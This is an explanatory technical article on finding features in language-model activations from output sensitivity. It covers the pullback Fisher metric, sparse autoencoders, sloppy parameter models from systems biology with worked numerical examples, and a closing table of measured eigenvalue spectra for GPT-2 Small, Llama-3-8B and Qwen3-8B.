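# Stiff and sloppy directions in activation space as a way to find features without a dataset

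## What are features, activations and output sensitivity?

A neural network computes its output in layers, and its activation at each layer is a long list of numbers. A direction in which these numbers can change is stiff if a small change along it alters the output a lot, and sloppy if even a sizeable change along it barely alters the output. Both words come from physics, where they describe combinations of a model's parameters. Some researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks, hope that the stiff directions are the concepts a network computes with. The idea is attractive partly because the usual search for such concepts starts from a dataset of millions of stored activations, whereas the stiff directions at a given input can be computed from the network's weights and that input alone.

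### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a residual stream, which is the running sum of the token's first vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds the result of its computation back to the stream. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In a transformer, "activation" usually means the value of this stream at one layer and one position.

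At the end of the stack the model has to turn the last vector, the final hidden state h_L, into a prediction of the next token. It multiplies h_L by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and so gets one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b), where z = W_U h_L + b_U

The output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities the same, so a change to h_L that raises all the logits equally has no effect on the output, however large the change is.

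No single coordinate of the stream is special. If you rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. So anyone looking for meaning in an activation looks at directions rather than individual numbers.

### Concepts as directions

The working assumption in most of this research, the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives it in this form:

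h = b + Σ_j α_j v_j

Here b is a constant, each v_j is a unit vector for one concept, and α_j is the amount of that concept in the activation h. The classic example is arithmetic on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". If the assumption holds, we can measure a concept by projecting the activation onto v_j, and strengthen it by adding more of v_j.

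Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version looks false, since several language models seem to lay out the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and any test of it depends on a good guess about what the features are. For example, the survey describes a network, studied by Nanda and colleagues, that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to activations, could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. Later probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, which showed that the information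 had been in linear form all along.

### Superposition

A space with d dimensions can have only d directions at right angles to one another, but a language model plausibly represents many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which three features are represented by arrows of length one in a plane, spread 120° apart. The inner product of any two arrows is −½. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the readings along the three arrows are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so the network recovers all three values exactly from two dimensions. If two features are active at strength t, the network identifies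 the right pair but reads each at half strength, t/2. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder could tell those two cases apart.

So overlap causes little interference when features are rare, but a lot when they often occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in small networks trained on synthetic data. When features were usually active, the networks kept only as many as they had dimensions. As the features became sparser, the networks represented extra ones in overlapping directions, arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that these results settle little about real networks.

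### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, it may be possible to work backwards from many activations to the directions. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, ran a language model on a body of text and stored its activations at a chosen layer, about seven million of them in one experiment. They then trained a second, much smaller network to reproduce each stored activation x by way of a wide middle layer:

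c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

The rows of M form the dictionary. Each row is a candidate direction, and there are more rows than the activation has dimensions. The coefficients in c give the amount of each direction in the rebuilt activation x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between x and x̂, which penalises a poor copy. The sparsity loss is the sum of the coefficients times a constant α. It pushes most coefficients to zero, so each copy uses only a few directions. The rows of M have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the sparsity loss by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients, without using fewer directions. The dictionaries can be large. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

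This loss is an average over the stored activations and doesn't measure what the model does with them afterwards. The dictionary fits whatever those activations contain, so a concept that never appears in the text gets no entry. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Experiments with different training sets have since confirmed that the dictionary depends on the data.

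The reconstruction loss also ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, which may not match how much they affect the output. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues, whose SAE had 593 dictionary entries clustered around one high-variance direction. Overwriting that direction at every position after the first barely changed the model's output. When Braun and colleagues instead trained an SAE to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers, that cluster had two entries.

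### How to measure a response

The alternative is to start from the output and ask which changes to an activation affect it. This takes a few pieces of mathematics.

The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of a later quantity with respect to an earlier one. For the final hidden state h_L and an earlier activation h, J = ∂h_L/∂h, and a small change δ to h changes h_L by about Jδ.

An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a vector v that A stretches or shrinks without turning, so Av = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. J turns most vectors, so singular vectors are more useful for describing J itself. They come in pairs, an input vector v_i and an output vector u_i, with J v_i = σ_i u_i. The input vectors are at right angles to one another, and the singular value σ_i is the factor by which J magnifies a step along v_i. The v_i are also the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, with eigenvalues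 σ_i². If J magnifies one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, the singular values differ by a factor of 30 and the eigenvalues by a factor of 900, so a plot of eigenvalues can make the difference in magnification look larger than it is.

A large move of the final hidden state need not change the prediction, as the example of equal logits showed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the predictions themselves. For a distribution p before the change and q after it,

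KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p_a log(p_a / q_a)

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Fisher information measures how quickly a distribution moves when the numbers that determine it change slightly. Its general formula is F = E[s sᵀ], where s is the gradient of log p with respect to those numbers. For a softmax output, with the final hidden state as the numbers in question, this works out as the covariance of the unembedding rows w_a, weighted by the model's current probabilities:

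H = Σ_a p_a (w_a − w̄)(w_a − w̄)ᵀ

where w̄ is the probability-weighted average row. A vocabulary of two tokens makes the formula concrete. H then reduces to p(1 − p) times a matrix built from the difference w_1 − w_2, so the only changes that count are those that favour one token over the other. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it gives one token 99%. The same nudge to the logits therefore moves an undecided prediction about 25 times as far, in KL divergence, as a confident one. Sensitivity is a property of a direction at a particular input, and the model's confidence there is part of it.

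Pulling H back to an inner layer with the Jacobian J gives the pullback Fisher metric G = JᵀHJ. For a small change δ at that layer, the KL divergence is about ½ δᵀGδ. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked this approximation on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000. The stiff directions are the eigenvectors of G with large eigenvalues, and the sloppy directions are those with tiny eigenvalues. Some studies leave out H and use JᵀJ.

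To compare directions, we have to take steps of equal length along each. But length in activation space is partly a convention, and so is what counts as a "small" step. We can stretch the space and undo the stretch in the following layers without changing the model's behaviour. Picozzi makes this point against ordinary distances between activations. It also applies to eigenvectors, because the stretch changes which directions are stiffest.

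### Do stiff directions coincide with features?

There is a fair argument that if a network reacts to some directions and not others, the ones it reacts to should be its features. A feature that the network computes with has to affect something later in the network. In superposition, each active feature also causes small false readings of neighbouring features, so a reliable network ought to damp small disturbances in general while still responding to a feature that is really present.

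People use "feature" for three different properties of a direction, none of which implies another. The output may be sensitive to the direction. People may be able to interpret it, which means they can say in words what a large amount of it indicates. The network may use it as a unit, which means later layers compute with the amount of it as a single quantity.

The evidence is most plentiful in interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe can succeed by picking up a correlate, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and that later layers may never use the property it reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports clear cases of unused information in image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another run at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes found little about the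 count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions with high accuracy, but the same swap no longer affected the answer. These experiments tested whole positions rather than single directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) is more relevant here. It ranks the same SAE features in a language model twice, once by how heavily a probe relies on them and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Interventions on features from each ranking suggested that many of the features the probe relied on did not drive the model's behaviour.

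Good descriptions are not much of a guarantee either. Shi and colleagues report a control experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions of SAEs random or nearly random and trained the rest as usual. On a test of how accurately written descriptions predict when a dictionary entry is active, these SAEs scored 0.87, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90.

Output sensitivity doesn't identify which directions a model uses as units. Suppose a model uses one direction for French text and another, at right angles, for plural nouns, and both affect the output equally. A step halfway between them changes the output as much as an equally long step along either, even though no layer uses "French-and-plural" as a single quantity. Every direction in that plane is equally stiff, so the choice of eigenvectors within it is arbitrary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*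 (2026) lists among common overreaches the practice of identifying a subspace and then attaching meanings to individual directions inside it.

A unit can also appear insensitive at a particular input. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(w·h − 1), where w is a unit vector, has zero derivative at an input where w·h is 0.2. Moving h by 0.5 along w still produces no output, but moving it by 1 switches the neuron on. The Jacobian at that input therefore doesn't show that the network's output can depend on w·h through this neuron.

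A unit need not mean anything to people. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues had in mind a definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. A property can meet this definition even if people have no word for it.

The goal of this line of research is to find directions that the model uses as units, which is the hardest of the three properties to establish. One can compute sensitivity from derivatives and test an interpretation on new text. An intervention that changes behaviour shows that a direction matters, but a direction made of half of one feature and half of another would also pass that test. Shi and colleagues set a higher standard, which is that a full explanation in terms of features should predict what the model will do under changes that nobody used to build the explanation.

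## What did research on sloppy models find?

### Origins in cell biology

Researchers first described stiff and sloppy directions in models of living cells. A typical model is a set of differential equations for the concentrations of proteins and other molecules. Its parameters are quantities such as reaction rates. Biologists can rarely measure these inside a cell, so they usually fit all the parameters at once by looking for values that make the model's output match their data.

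Kevin Brown and James Sethna studied such fits in 2003 and called the models sloppy. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues discuss the standard example, a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007). Brown and colleagues had fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, but the model still made precise predictions about experiments outside the fit, and laboratory tests confirmed some of them.

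To find out how common this was, Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models, which covered subjects such as cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism and had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. For each model they took the published parameter values θ* and measured how far other values θ would move the predicted concentrations:

χ²(θ) = ½ × average of [(y_s(t; θ) − y_s(t; θ*)) / σ_s]²

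Here y_s(t) is the concentration of molecule s at time t, σ_s is its largest value, and the average runs over molecules, experimental conditions and time. They then computed the matrix of second derivatives of χ² at θ*. The residuals are zero there, so the terms containing second derivatives of the predictions vanish, and the matrix is JᵀJ up to a constant, where J holds the first derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters. They used the logarithms of the parameters as coordinates, so that a step means a relative change, which can be compared across parameters with different units, such as a rate and a concentration.

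All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The distance you can move along an eigenvector before χ² reaches a given value is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the region of equally good parameter values was generally over a thousand times longer in its sloppiest direction than in its stiffest. The eigenvalues were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between important and unimportant combinations. If 48 eigenvalues are spaced this way over a factor of a million, each is about three-quarters of the one before, so any line between stiff and sloppy is a matter of choice.

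The pattern also appears outside biology. A companion paper, *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007), shows it for a quantum wave function and for a sum of 48 decaying exponentials. In the paper's counterexample, a plane fitted to data, all the eigenvalues were about the same size.

### An example with two parameters

The smallest version of the exponential model has two decay rates, a and b:

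y(t) = exp(−at) + exp(−bt)

Suppose we measure y at t = 1 and t = 2, and the true rates are a = 1 and b = 1.2. The derivative of y(t) with respect to a is −t·exp(−at), and likewise for b, so the Jacobian has one row per measurement:

J = [ −0.368  −0.301 ; −0.271  −0.181 ]

The two columns are nearly proportional. Raising a has almost the same effect on the measurements as raising b, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. Multiplying out gives

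JᵀJ = [ 0.209  0.160 ; 0.160  0.124 ]

whose eigenvalues are about 0.332 and 0.00066, a ratio of about 500. The stiff eigenvector is (0.79, 0.61), which is roughly the sum of the rates. The sloppy one is (0.61, −0.79), roughly their difference. Changing each rate by 0.1 shows the contrast:

| Change | a | b | y(1) | y(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.669 | 0.226 |
| Both rates up | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.605 | 0.185 |
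| One up, one down | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.666 | 0.222 |

Raising both rates lowers the measurements by 10% and 18%, but moving the rates towards each other lowers the measurements by only 0.5% and 2%. This second combined change is sloppy, even though a change in either rate alone would be easy to see.

The eigenvalues describe the effect of small steps, and they are least reliable in the sloppy directions. The sloppy eigenvalue implies that a step of 0.5 along (0.61, −0.79) should move the pair of measurements by a distance of 0.013, but it moves them by 0.069, more than five times as far. Gutenkunst and colleagues explain that the quadratic term is small in a sloppy direction, so higher-order terms dominate at smaller step sizes. In their growth-factor model, an estimate that relied on the quadratic term badly overstated the uncertainty of one prediction, and they warn that such estimates can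 also understate uncertainty.

### Why predictions can be firm when parameters are not

If each measurement in the example has a standard error of 0.01, the Fisher information is JᵀJ/0.01². Its inverse gives the variance of any combination of fitted parameters, by a standard formula that *Think before you fit* (2025) sets out for biological models. The standard error along an eigenvector of JᵀJ with eigenvalue λ is therefore 0.01/√λ, which is 0.017 in the stiff direction and 0.39 in the sloppy one. The sloppy direction changes both rates, so a and b are each uncertain by about a quarter of their values.

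The same fit predicts that y is 0.388 at t = 1.5, with a standard error of 0.008, or 2%. The error is small because y(1.5) depends on almost the same combination of rates as the measurements do. At t = 10, the standard error is larger than the predicted value. By then, most of what remains of y comes from the slower exponential, so the prediction depends on which rate is smaller and by how much. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) state that predictions are well constrained as long as they depend on the same stiff combinations as the data.

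Gutenkunst and colleagues also considered measuring the parameters one by one instead of fitting them together. One prediction of the growth-factor model involves 24 parameters, and biologists would have to measure all of them to within 25% to match the precision of the original fit. If they measured 23 that well but knew the last only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would be useless for about 18 of the 24 possible choices of the last parameter. A joint fit leaves its errors in the sloppy directions, where they have little effect on the prediction, but errors from separate measurements also fall along the stiff directions.

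The geometric picture behind this is the model manifold, the set of all predictions a model can make as its parameters vary. In the example, y(1) = u + v and y(2) = u² + v², where u = exp(−a) and v = exp(−b) are each between 0 and 1. If y(1) is 0.669, y(2) must lie between 0.224, where the rates are equal, and 0.448, where one rate is infinite and its exponential is zero. So the possible pairs of measurements fill a thin curved region with three edges, one where the two rates are equal, one where a rate is infinite, and one where a rate is zero.

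Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, use the same two exponentials to introduce the hyperribbon. A ribbon's width is a small fraction of its length, and its thickness is a small fraction of its width. The manifold of a sloppy model continues that sequence through many more dimensions. They measure the manifold's widths by following geodesics, the shortest paths on the manifold, from a starting point to the edges. In a range of models, each width is smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor, much as the eigenvalues are.

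Models that predict smooth curves provably must have a hierarchy like this. Suppose every prediction is a power series in t with coefficients between −1 and 1, and t stays between −T and T, with T below 1. Cutting the series off after N terms then causes an error of at most Tᴺ/(1 − T). With T = 0.5 and N = 10, that is 0.002. Ten coefficients therefore fix the whole curve to within 0.002, however many parameters the model has. Later coefficients matter less and less because higher powers of t are smaller. This argument covers least-squares models with smooth predictions. For other sloppy models, such as those that predict probabilities, Quinn and colleagues report the same hierarchy as an empirical finding.

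### Eigenvectors mix parameters

In the survey of 17 models, Gutenkunst and colleagues found that eigenvectors often had large components from many different parameters, so a stiff eigenvector did not necessarily point to one mechanism in the cell. They gave two reasons. Eigenvectors mix easily when their eigenvalues are close together, as they are among the many sloppy ones. A stiff eigenvector can also include unimportant parameters, because adding a parameter that hardly affects the output hardly changes the eigenvalue. They concluded that the eigenvectors might not be useful for simplifying models.

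*Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026) describes one exception, a model of an electrical grid whose eigenvalues span eleven orders of magnitude and whose well-determined directions line up with six individual parameters. According to the paper, the geometric theory fails to explain why they line up or when they should not.

To get simplifications that people can understand, Transtrum and Qiu (2014), in *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries*, start from a sloppy eigenvector but don't try to interpret it. Their manifold boundary approximation method has four steps:

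1. Find the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Follow a geodesic in that direction until it reaches an edge of the manifold.
3. Work out which limit of the equations the edge represents, and take that limit. This leaves a model with one parameter fewer.
4. Refit the simpler model to the behaviour of the original one.

They repeat the steps until the model is simple enough. In the two-exponential example, the sloppy direction that raises a and lowers b soon reaches the edge where the rates are equal and the model becomes 2exp(−rt), with a single rate r. Refitting gives r ≈ 1.093, which reproduces both measurements to within 0.002.

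In larger models the direction changes along the way. At the start, the least sensitive combination involves nearly all the parameters. Near the edge, the smallest eigenvalue separates from the others and falls towards zero, and its eigenvector turns until only the few parameters that are heading for a limit remain. In one step on the growth-factor model, these were two constants in the formula for a reaction between molecules A and B:

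k[A][B] / (K + [A]) → (k/K)[A][B]

Both k and K go to infinity while their ratio stays finite, which means the reaction never saturates. Steps like this reduced the model from 48 parameters to 12 and from 15 differential equations to 6, and it still fitted the same data. One of the 12 remaining parameters replaces a chain of reactions, and its formula shows how it depends on seven of the original parameters.

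The results are interpretable because the original equations, whose terms already have a meaning, turn into simpler equations at the edges. The method therefore needs edges. Transtrum and Qiu give an example of a polynomial model whose manifold is a smooth ellipsoid, which has a clear hierarchy of widths but no corners to move to. Some useful simplifications also lie away from the edges. If the coupling between two magnetic atoms can be positive or negative, the natural simplification is to set it to zero, which is in the middle of its range. Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss this.

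Ecologists have recently started using the method too. *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting* (2025) argues that typical population curves contain too little information to determine all N(N + 1) parameters in a standard model of N interacting species, then applies the method to that model.

### Is sloppiness a property of the model?

The title of the 2007 survey called sloppiness universal, and critics replied that it depends on choices the modeller makes.

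One such choice is the coordinates. If we express a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz, the corresponding row and column of the Fisher information change by a factor of 1,000, although no prediction changes. In the two-exponential example, if we measured the sloppy combination in units 22 times larger, both eigenvalues would be 0.33. Supporters of the theory accept this, and Transtrum and colleagues point out that a linear change of parameters can turn the Fisher information into any positive definite matrix (a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues).

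There are two answers to the objection that the eigenvalues depend on the choice of coordinates. Gutenkunst and colleagues argue that reaction rates and binding strengths are not arbitrary coordinates, because experiments and evolution act on them. They also report a version of the growth-factor model with every rate and concentration set to one. Its eigenvalues still spanned five orders of magnitude, so mismatched scales can't be the whole explanation. The other answer is to measure the widths of the manifold, which don't depend on coordinates. Transtrum and colleagues found that the square roots of the eigenvalues are a reliable guide to the widths when the parameters are logarithms or otherwise free of units. This second answer works, but it means that the eigenvalues alone don't show that a model is simple and have to be checked against the widths.

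The ratio of the eigenvalues also depends on the choice of measurements. If we measured the two exponentials at t = 1 and t = 1.1, the second measurement would nearly repeat the first, and the ratio would be about 42,000 instead of 500. Measuring at t = 0.5 and t = 2 would reduce it to about 200.

In *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014) studied this effect by filling J with random numbers. When the entries were independent, the eigenvalues covered about one decade. They then made neighbouring time points similar and most measurements insensitive to most parameters, as in real experiments. The eigenvalues now covered about six decades, with nearly even spacing, although J contained nothing about any particular cell. They also took a simulated gene network with 29 parameters and searched 53,040 possible measurements for an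 informative selection. The best selections gave eigenvalues that covered less than two decades, even with only 29 measurements.

So sloppiness depends on both the model and the set of measurements, as Gutenkunst and colleagues had also acknowledged. However, the search had advantages that a laboratory lacks. It used the true parameter values and could choose among hundreds of combinations of genetic interventions.

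*Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) shows that the parameters of a sloppy model can still be estimated, although some modellers took sloppiness to mean that they couldn't be. Sloppiness depends on the ratio between eigenvalues, while the precision of an estimate depends on how large the smallest eigenvalue is compared with the noise. If we cut the measurement error in the two-exponential example from 0.01 to 0.0001, the ratio is still 500, but we know both rates to within 0.3%. In a simulated chain of 14 reactions, well-chosen experiments brought the average uncertainty of the 16 parameters below 5%, even though the model was still sloppy.

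White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, accept the distinction but argue that forcing every parameter to be measurable can make a model less predictive. Another team had picked five experiments, from about 164,000 candidates, that should fix all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model to within 10%. White and colleagues simulated those experiments with a more detailed, 70-parameter model of the same cell and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. The total squared error should have been about 7,000, but it was never below 96,000. The new experiments depended on details that the smaller model leaves out, and that model lost its predictive power even though its parameters were fairly well determined.

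### Sloppiness in the weights of neural networks

A neural network is also a model with many parameters, its weights. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that in typical networks, the vast majority of eigenvalues of the Fisher information for the weights are vanishingly small. The paper follows up a 2024 study in which Mao and colleagues trained networks with many architectures and training methods, and found that the networks' predictions moved through the same low-dimensional region during training.

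One explanation is that the sloppiness comes from the task and the data. This is easiest to see in a linear model, which predicts w·x from an input x. The derivative of the prediction with respect to the weights w is x itself, so J has one training input per row, and

JᵀJ = Σ x xᵀ

The weights are then exactly as sloppy as the inputs. For instance, neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a few broad patterns account for most of the variation, and weights that respond to anything else hardly affect the predictions. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* reports that the correlation matrices of several types of real data have eigenvalues that drop off sharply, and calls such data sloppy.

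Correlations in the data can't explain every case, because the eigenvalues can fall off geometrically even when the input is a single number, which has nothing to correlate with, according to the same paper. Smoothness can produce the pattern there, as in the power-series argument. A broad spectrum in weight space is therefore weak evidence that a network computes with a small set of concepts, since a smooth function of correlated inputs could have one anyway.

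### From parameters to activations

The search for features uses the same mathematics, but holds the weights fixed and varies the activation at one layer. The pullback Fisher metric G = JᵀHJ replaces JᵀJ. Whether its eigenvalues have the same broad, even spectrum has to be measured.

Several things that helped with parameters are missing for activations. The χ² of the biological models averages over many experiments, so a sloppy combination of parameters matters little in any of them. G describes only one activation at one input, and a direction that is sloppy there may be stiff at the next input. Biologists also know what each reaction rate means, so they can tell when an eigenvector mixes thirty of them. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such meanings, and the search is meant to find directions that do. Activations can be negative, so taking logarithms doesn't solve the problem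 of coordinates. Finally, sending a reaction rate to infinity simplifies the cell's equations, but an extreme activation doesn't change the network's equations.

An activation is closer to a state than to a parameter. Engineers use "state" to mean the internal condition of a system at one moment. Control theory simplifies states with balanced truncation, which Quinn and colleagues compare with the manifold boundary method. Balanced truncation uses two matrices. One measures observability, or how well the outputs reveal a state, and in a linear system it is JᵀJ for the map from the state to the later outputs. The other measures controllability, or how easily inputs can drive the system into that state. Engineers change coordinates to make the two matrices equal, then discard the states that score low on both.

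G corresponds only to observability. A direction can be stiff even if no text ever moves the activation along it, and checking whether any text does requires data. Balanced truncation accounts for both observability and controllability and works well for linear systems, but Quinn and colleagues note that its results are hard to interpret because the new coordinates mix physically meaningful states.

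## How is output sensitivity measured inside a language model?

The search for stiff directions depends on what the matrix G = JᵀHJ measures and how accurately. A short derivation shows why G gives the KL divergence caused by a small change in an activation.

### Deriving the pullback Fisher metric

Suppose the final hidden state moves from h_L to h_L + ε, and p and q are the predictions before and after. Under softmax, the log-probability of token a is

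log p_a = w_a·h_L + b_a − A(h_L), where A(h_L) = log Σ_b exp(w_b·h_L + b_b)

The function A makes the probabilities add up to one. If we put this into the formula for the KL divergence, most terms cancel and leave

KL(p‖q) = A(h_L + ε) − A(h_L) − w̄·ε

Expanding A(h_L + ε) in powers of ε gives the first-order term w̄·ε, because the gradient of A is w̄, the average unembedding row. This term cancels the −w̄·ε already in the divergence. The first-order terms must cancel because the divergence is zero at ε = 0 and never negative. The matrix of second derivatives of A is H, the covariance of the unembedding rows under the predicted distribution, so to second order KL ≈ ½ εᵀHε.

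A change δ at an earlier layer moves h_L by ε = Jδ, plus terms of order δ². Substituting this gives

KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ

The layers in between are nonlinear, but their curvature enters only at third order because the first-order term is zero. Computing G therefore requires only first derivatives of the network. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula this way and notes that G is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which some training methods use to approximate the curvature of the loss.

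Leaving out H gives JᵀJ, and δᵀJᵀJδ is the squared distance that the final hidden state moves. This can differ a lot from the change in the prediction. If a direction shifts probability between two tokens that each have a one-in-a-billion chance, δᵀJᵀJδ includes the whole movement, while δᵀGδ is close to zero. G is usually the better choice for studying what the model outputs, but JᵀJ has the advantage of not depending on which tokens are likely at that moment.

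G is also limited because it covers only the next token. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) splits the information in a hidden state into information about the next token and information about the tokens after that. Methods that draft several tokens at once rely on the second kind. A direction that carries the topic of the next sentence could be sloppy under G even though the model uses it.

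A model's width and vocabulary size limit how many independent directions can affect its output. Zhang proves that the rank of H is at most min(d, |V| − 1), where d is the width and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The limit uses |V| − 1 because the token probabilities must add up to one. The same limit applies to G, since multiplying by J can't raise the rank. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so the limit is 768 and every direction could matter a little. Sloppy directions in a language model generally have eigenvalues that are small but not exactly zero.

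### An example with three tokens

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits (x, y, 0), so that the final hidden state is just the pair (x, y). Suppose the later layers magnify the first coordinate of an activation by 3 and shrink the second to 0.3 of its size, so J = diag(3, 0.3). If the three tokens are equally likely, then

H = [ 2/9  −1/9 ; −1/9  2/9 ]

G = JᵀHJ = [ 2  −0.1 ; −0.1  0.02 ]

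The eigenvalues of G are about 2.005 and 0.015. The stiff eigenvector is (0.999, −0.050), which points almost along the first coordinate axis. A step of 0.1 along that axis should produce a divergence of ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.0100, and the exact value is 0.0103.

Now suppose the model is confident and gives the tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with the same J. The eigenvalues change to about 0.177 and 0.00045:

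| | JᵀJ | G, equal probabilities | G, 98% on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger eigenvalue | 9 | 2.005 | 0.177 |
| Smaller eigenvalue | 0.09 | 0.015 | 0.00045 |
| Ratio | 100 | 134 | 394 |

The top eigenvalue falls about elevenfold although the layers that produce J haven't changed. Stiffness therefore partly reflects the model's confidence. If we called a direction stiff when its eigenvalue exceeded 0.5, this model would have one stiff direction when its prediction is uncertain and none when its prediction is confident. Dividing by the largest eigenvalue removes the overall drop, but not the change in the ratio between the eigenvalues, which rises from 134 to 394. Anyone comparing spectra across inputs has to check that they don't differ only because of confidence.

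### Computing G without writing it down

For GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues computed G exactly. At the scale of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 8 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions, building J alone would take thousands of passes through the later layers for every input. Fortunately, the stiff eigenvectors can be found from products of G with individual vectors, and each product Gv takes three steps:

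1. Compute Jv, a Jacobian-vector product. Run the later layers from h + 0.0001v and from h − 0.0001v, then divide the difference between the two final hidden states by 0.0002.
2. Multiply the result by H. Keep only the 1,000 likeliest tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and use the covariance formula for H with those tokens.
3. Multiply by Jᵀ. For a fixed vector u, Jᵀu is the gradient of u·h_L with respect to h, which takes one backward pass.

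Wang and colleagues then use a randomised low-rank decomposition to extract the largest eigenvalues of G. They multiply G by 70 random vectors. G stretches each vector most along the stiff directions, so the 70 products span a space that contains the stiffest directions to a good approximation. Restricting G to that space gives a 70 × 70 matrix, and they keep its top 50 eigenvectors. The procedure takes 140 products in total and uses the weights and one prompt, but no stored activations.

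The loss from keeping only the likeliest tokens depends on the text. Wang and colleagues found that the spectrum stayed stable when they changed the number of tokens, but they worked with unusually concentrated predictions. On Picozzi's test prompts, the 512 likeliest tokens held only 90% of the probability on average, and even the top 1,024 held less than 99% in 94% of cases. The leading eigenvalues were still reliable, since a calculation with the full vocabulary gave the same pattern for ranks 2 to 80. The smallest eigenvalues are more doubtful, because discarding a token hides some directions that no other token would reveal. Picozzi also applies H over the whole vocabulary in closed form, which avoids the cut and takes one multiplication by W_U and one by its transpose.

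### Measured spectra

Wang and colleagues summarise each spectrum with two numbers. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The effective rank is a soft count of the directions that matter:

r_eff = exp(−Σ_i s_i log s_i), where s_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. In the three-token example with equal probabilities it is 1.04, so the second direction hardly counts. The medians for the three models were:

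| Model | Layer | Condition number | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 9.5 × 10⁷ | 18.2 |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 7.1 × 10⁷ | 28.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 116.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 4.9 × 10⁷ | 131.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 1.2 × 10⁴ | 4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 4.0 × 10³ | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 3.9 × 10³ | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 1.2 × 10⁵ | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 1.8 × 10⁴ | 4.5 |
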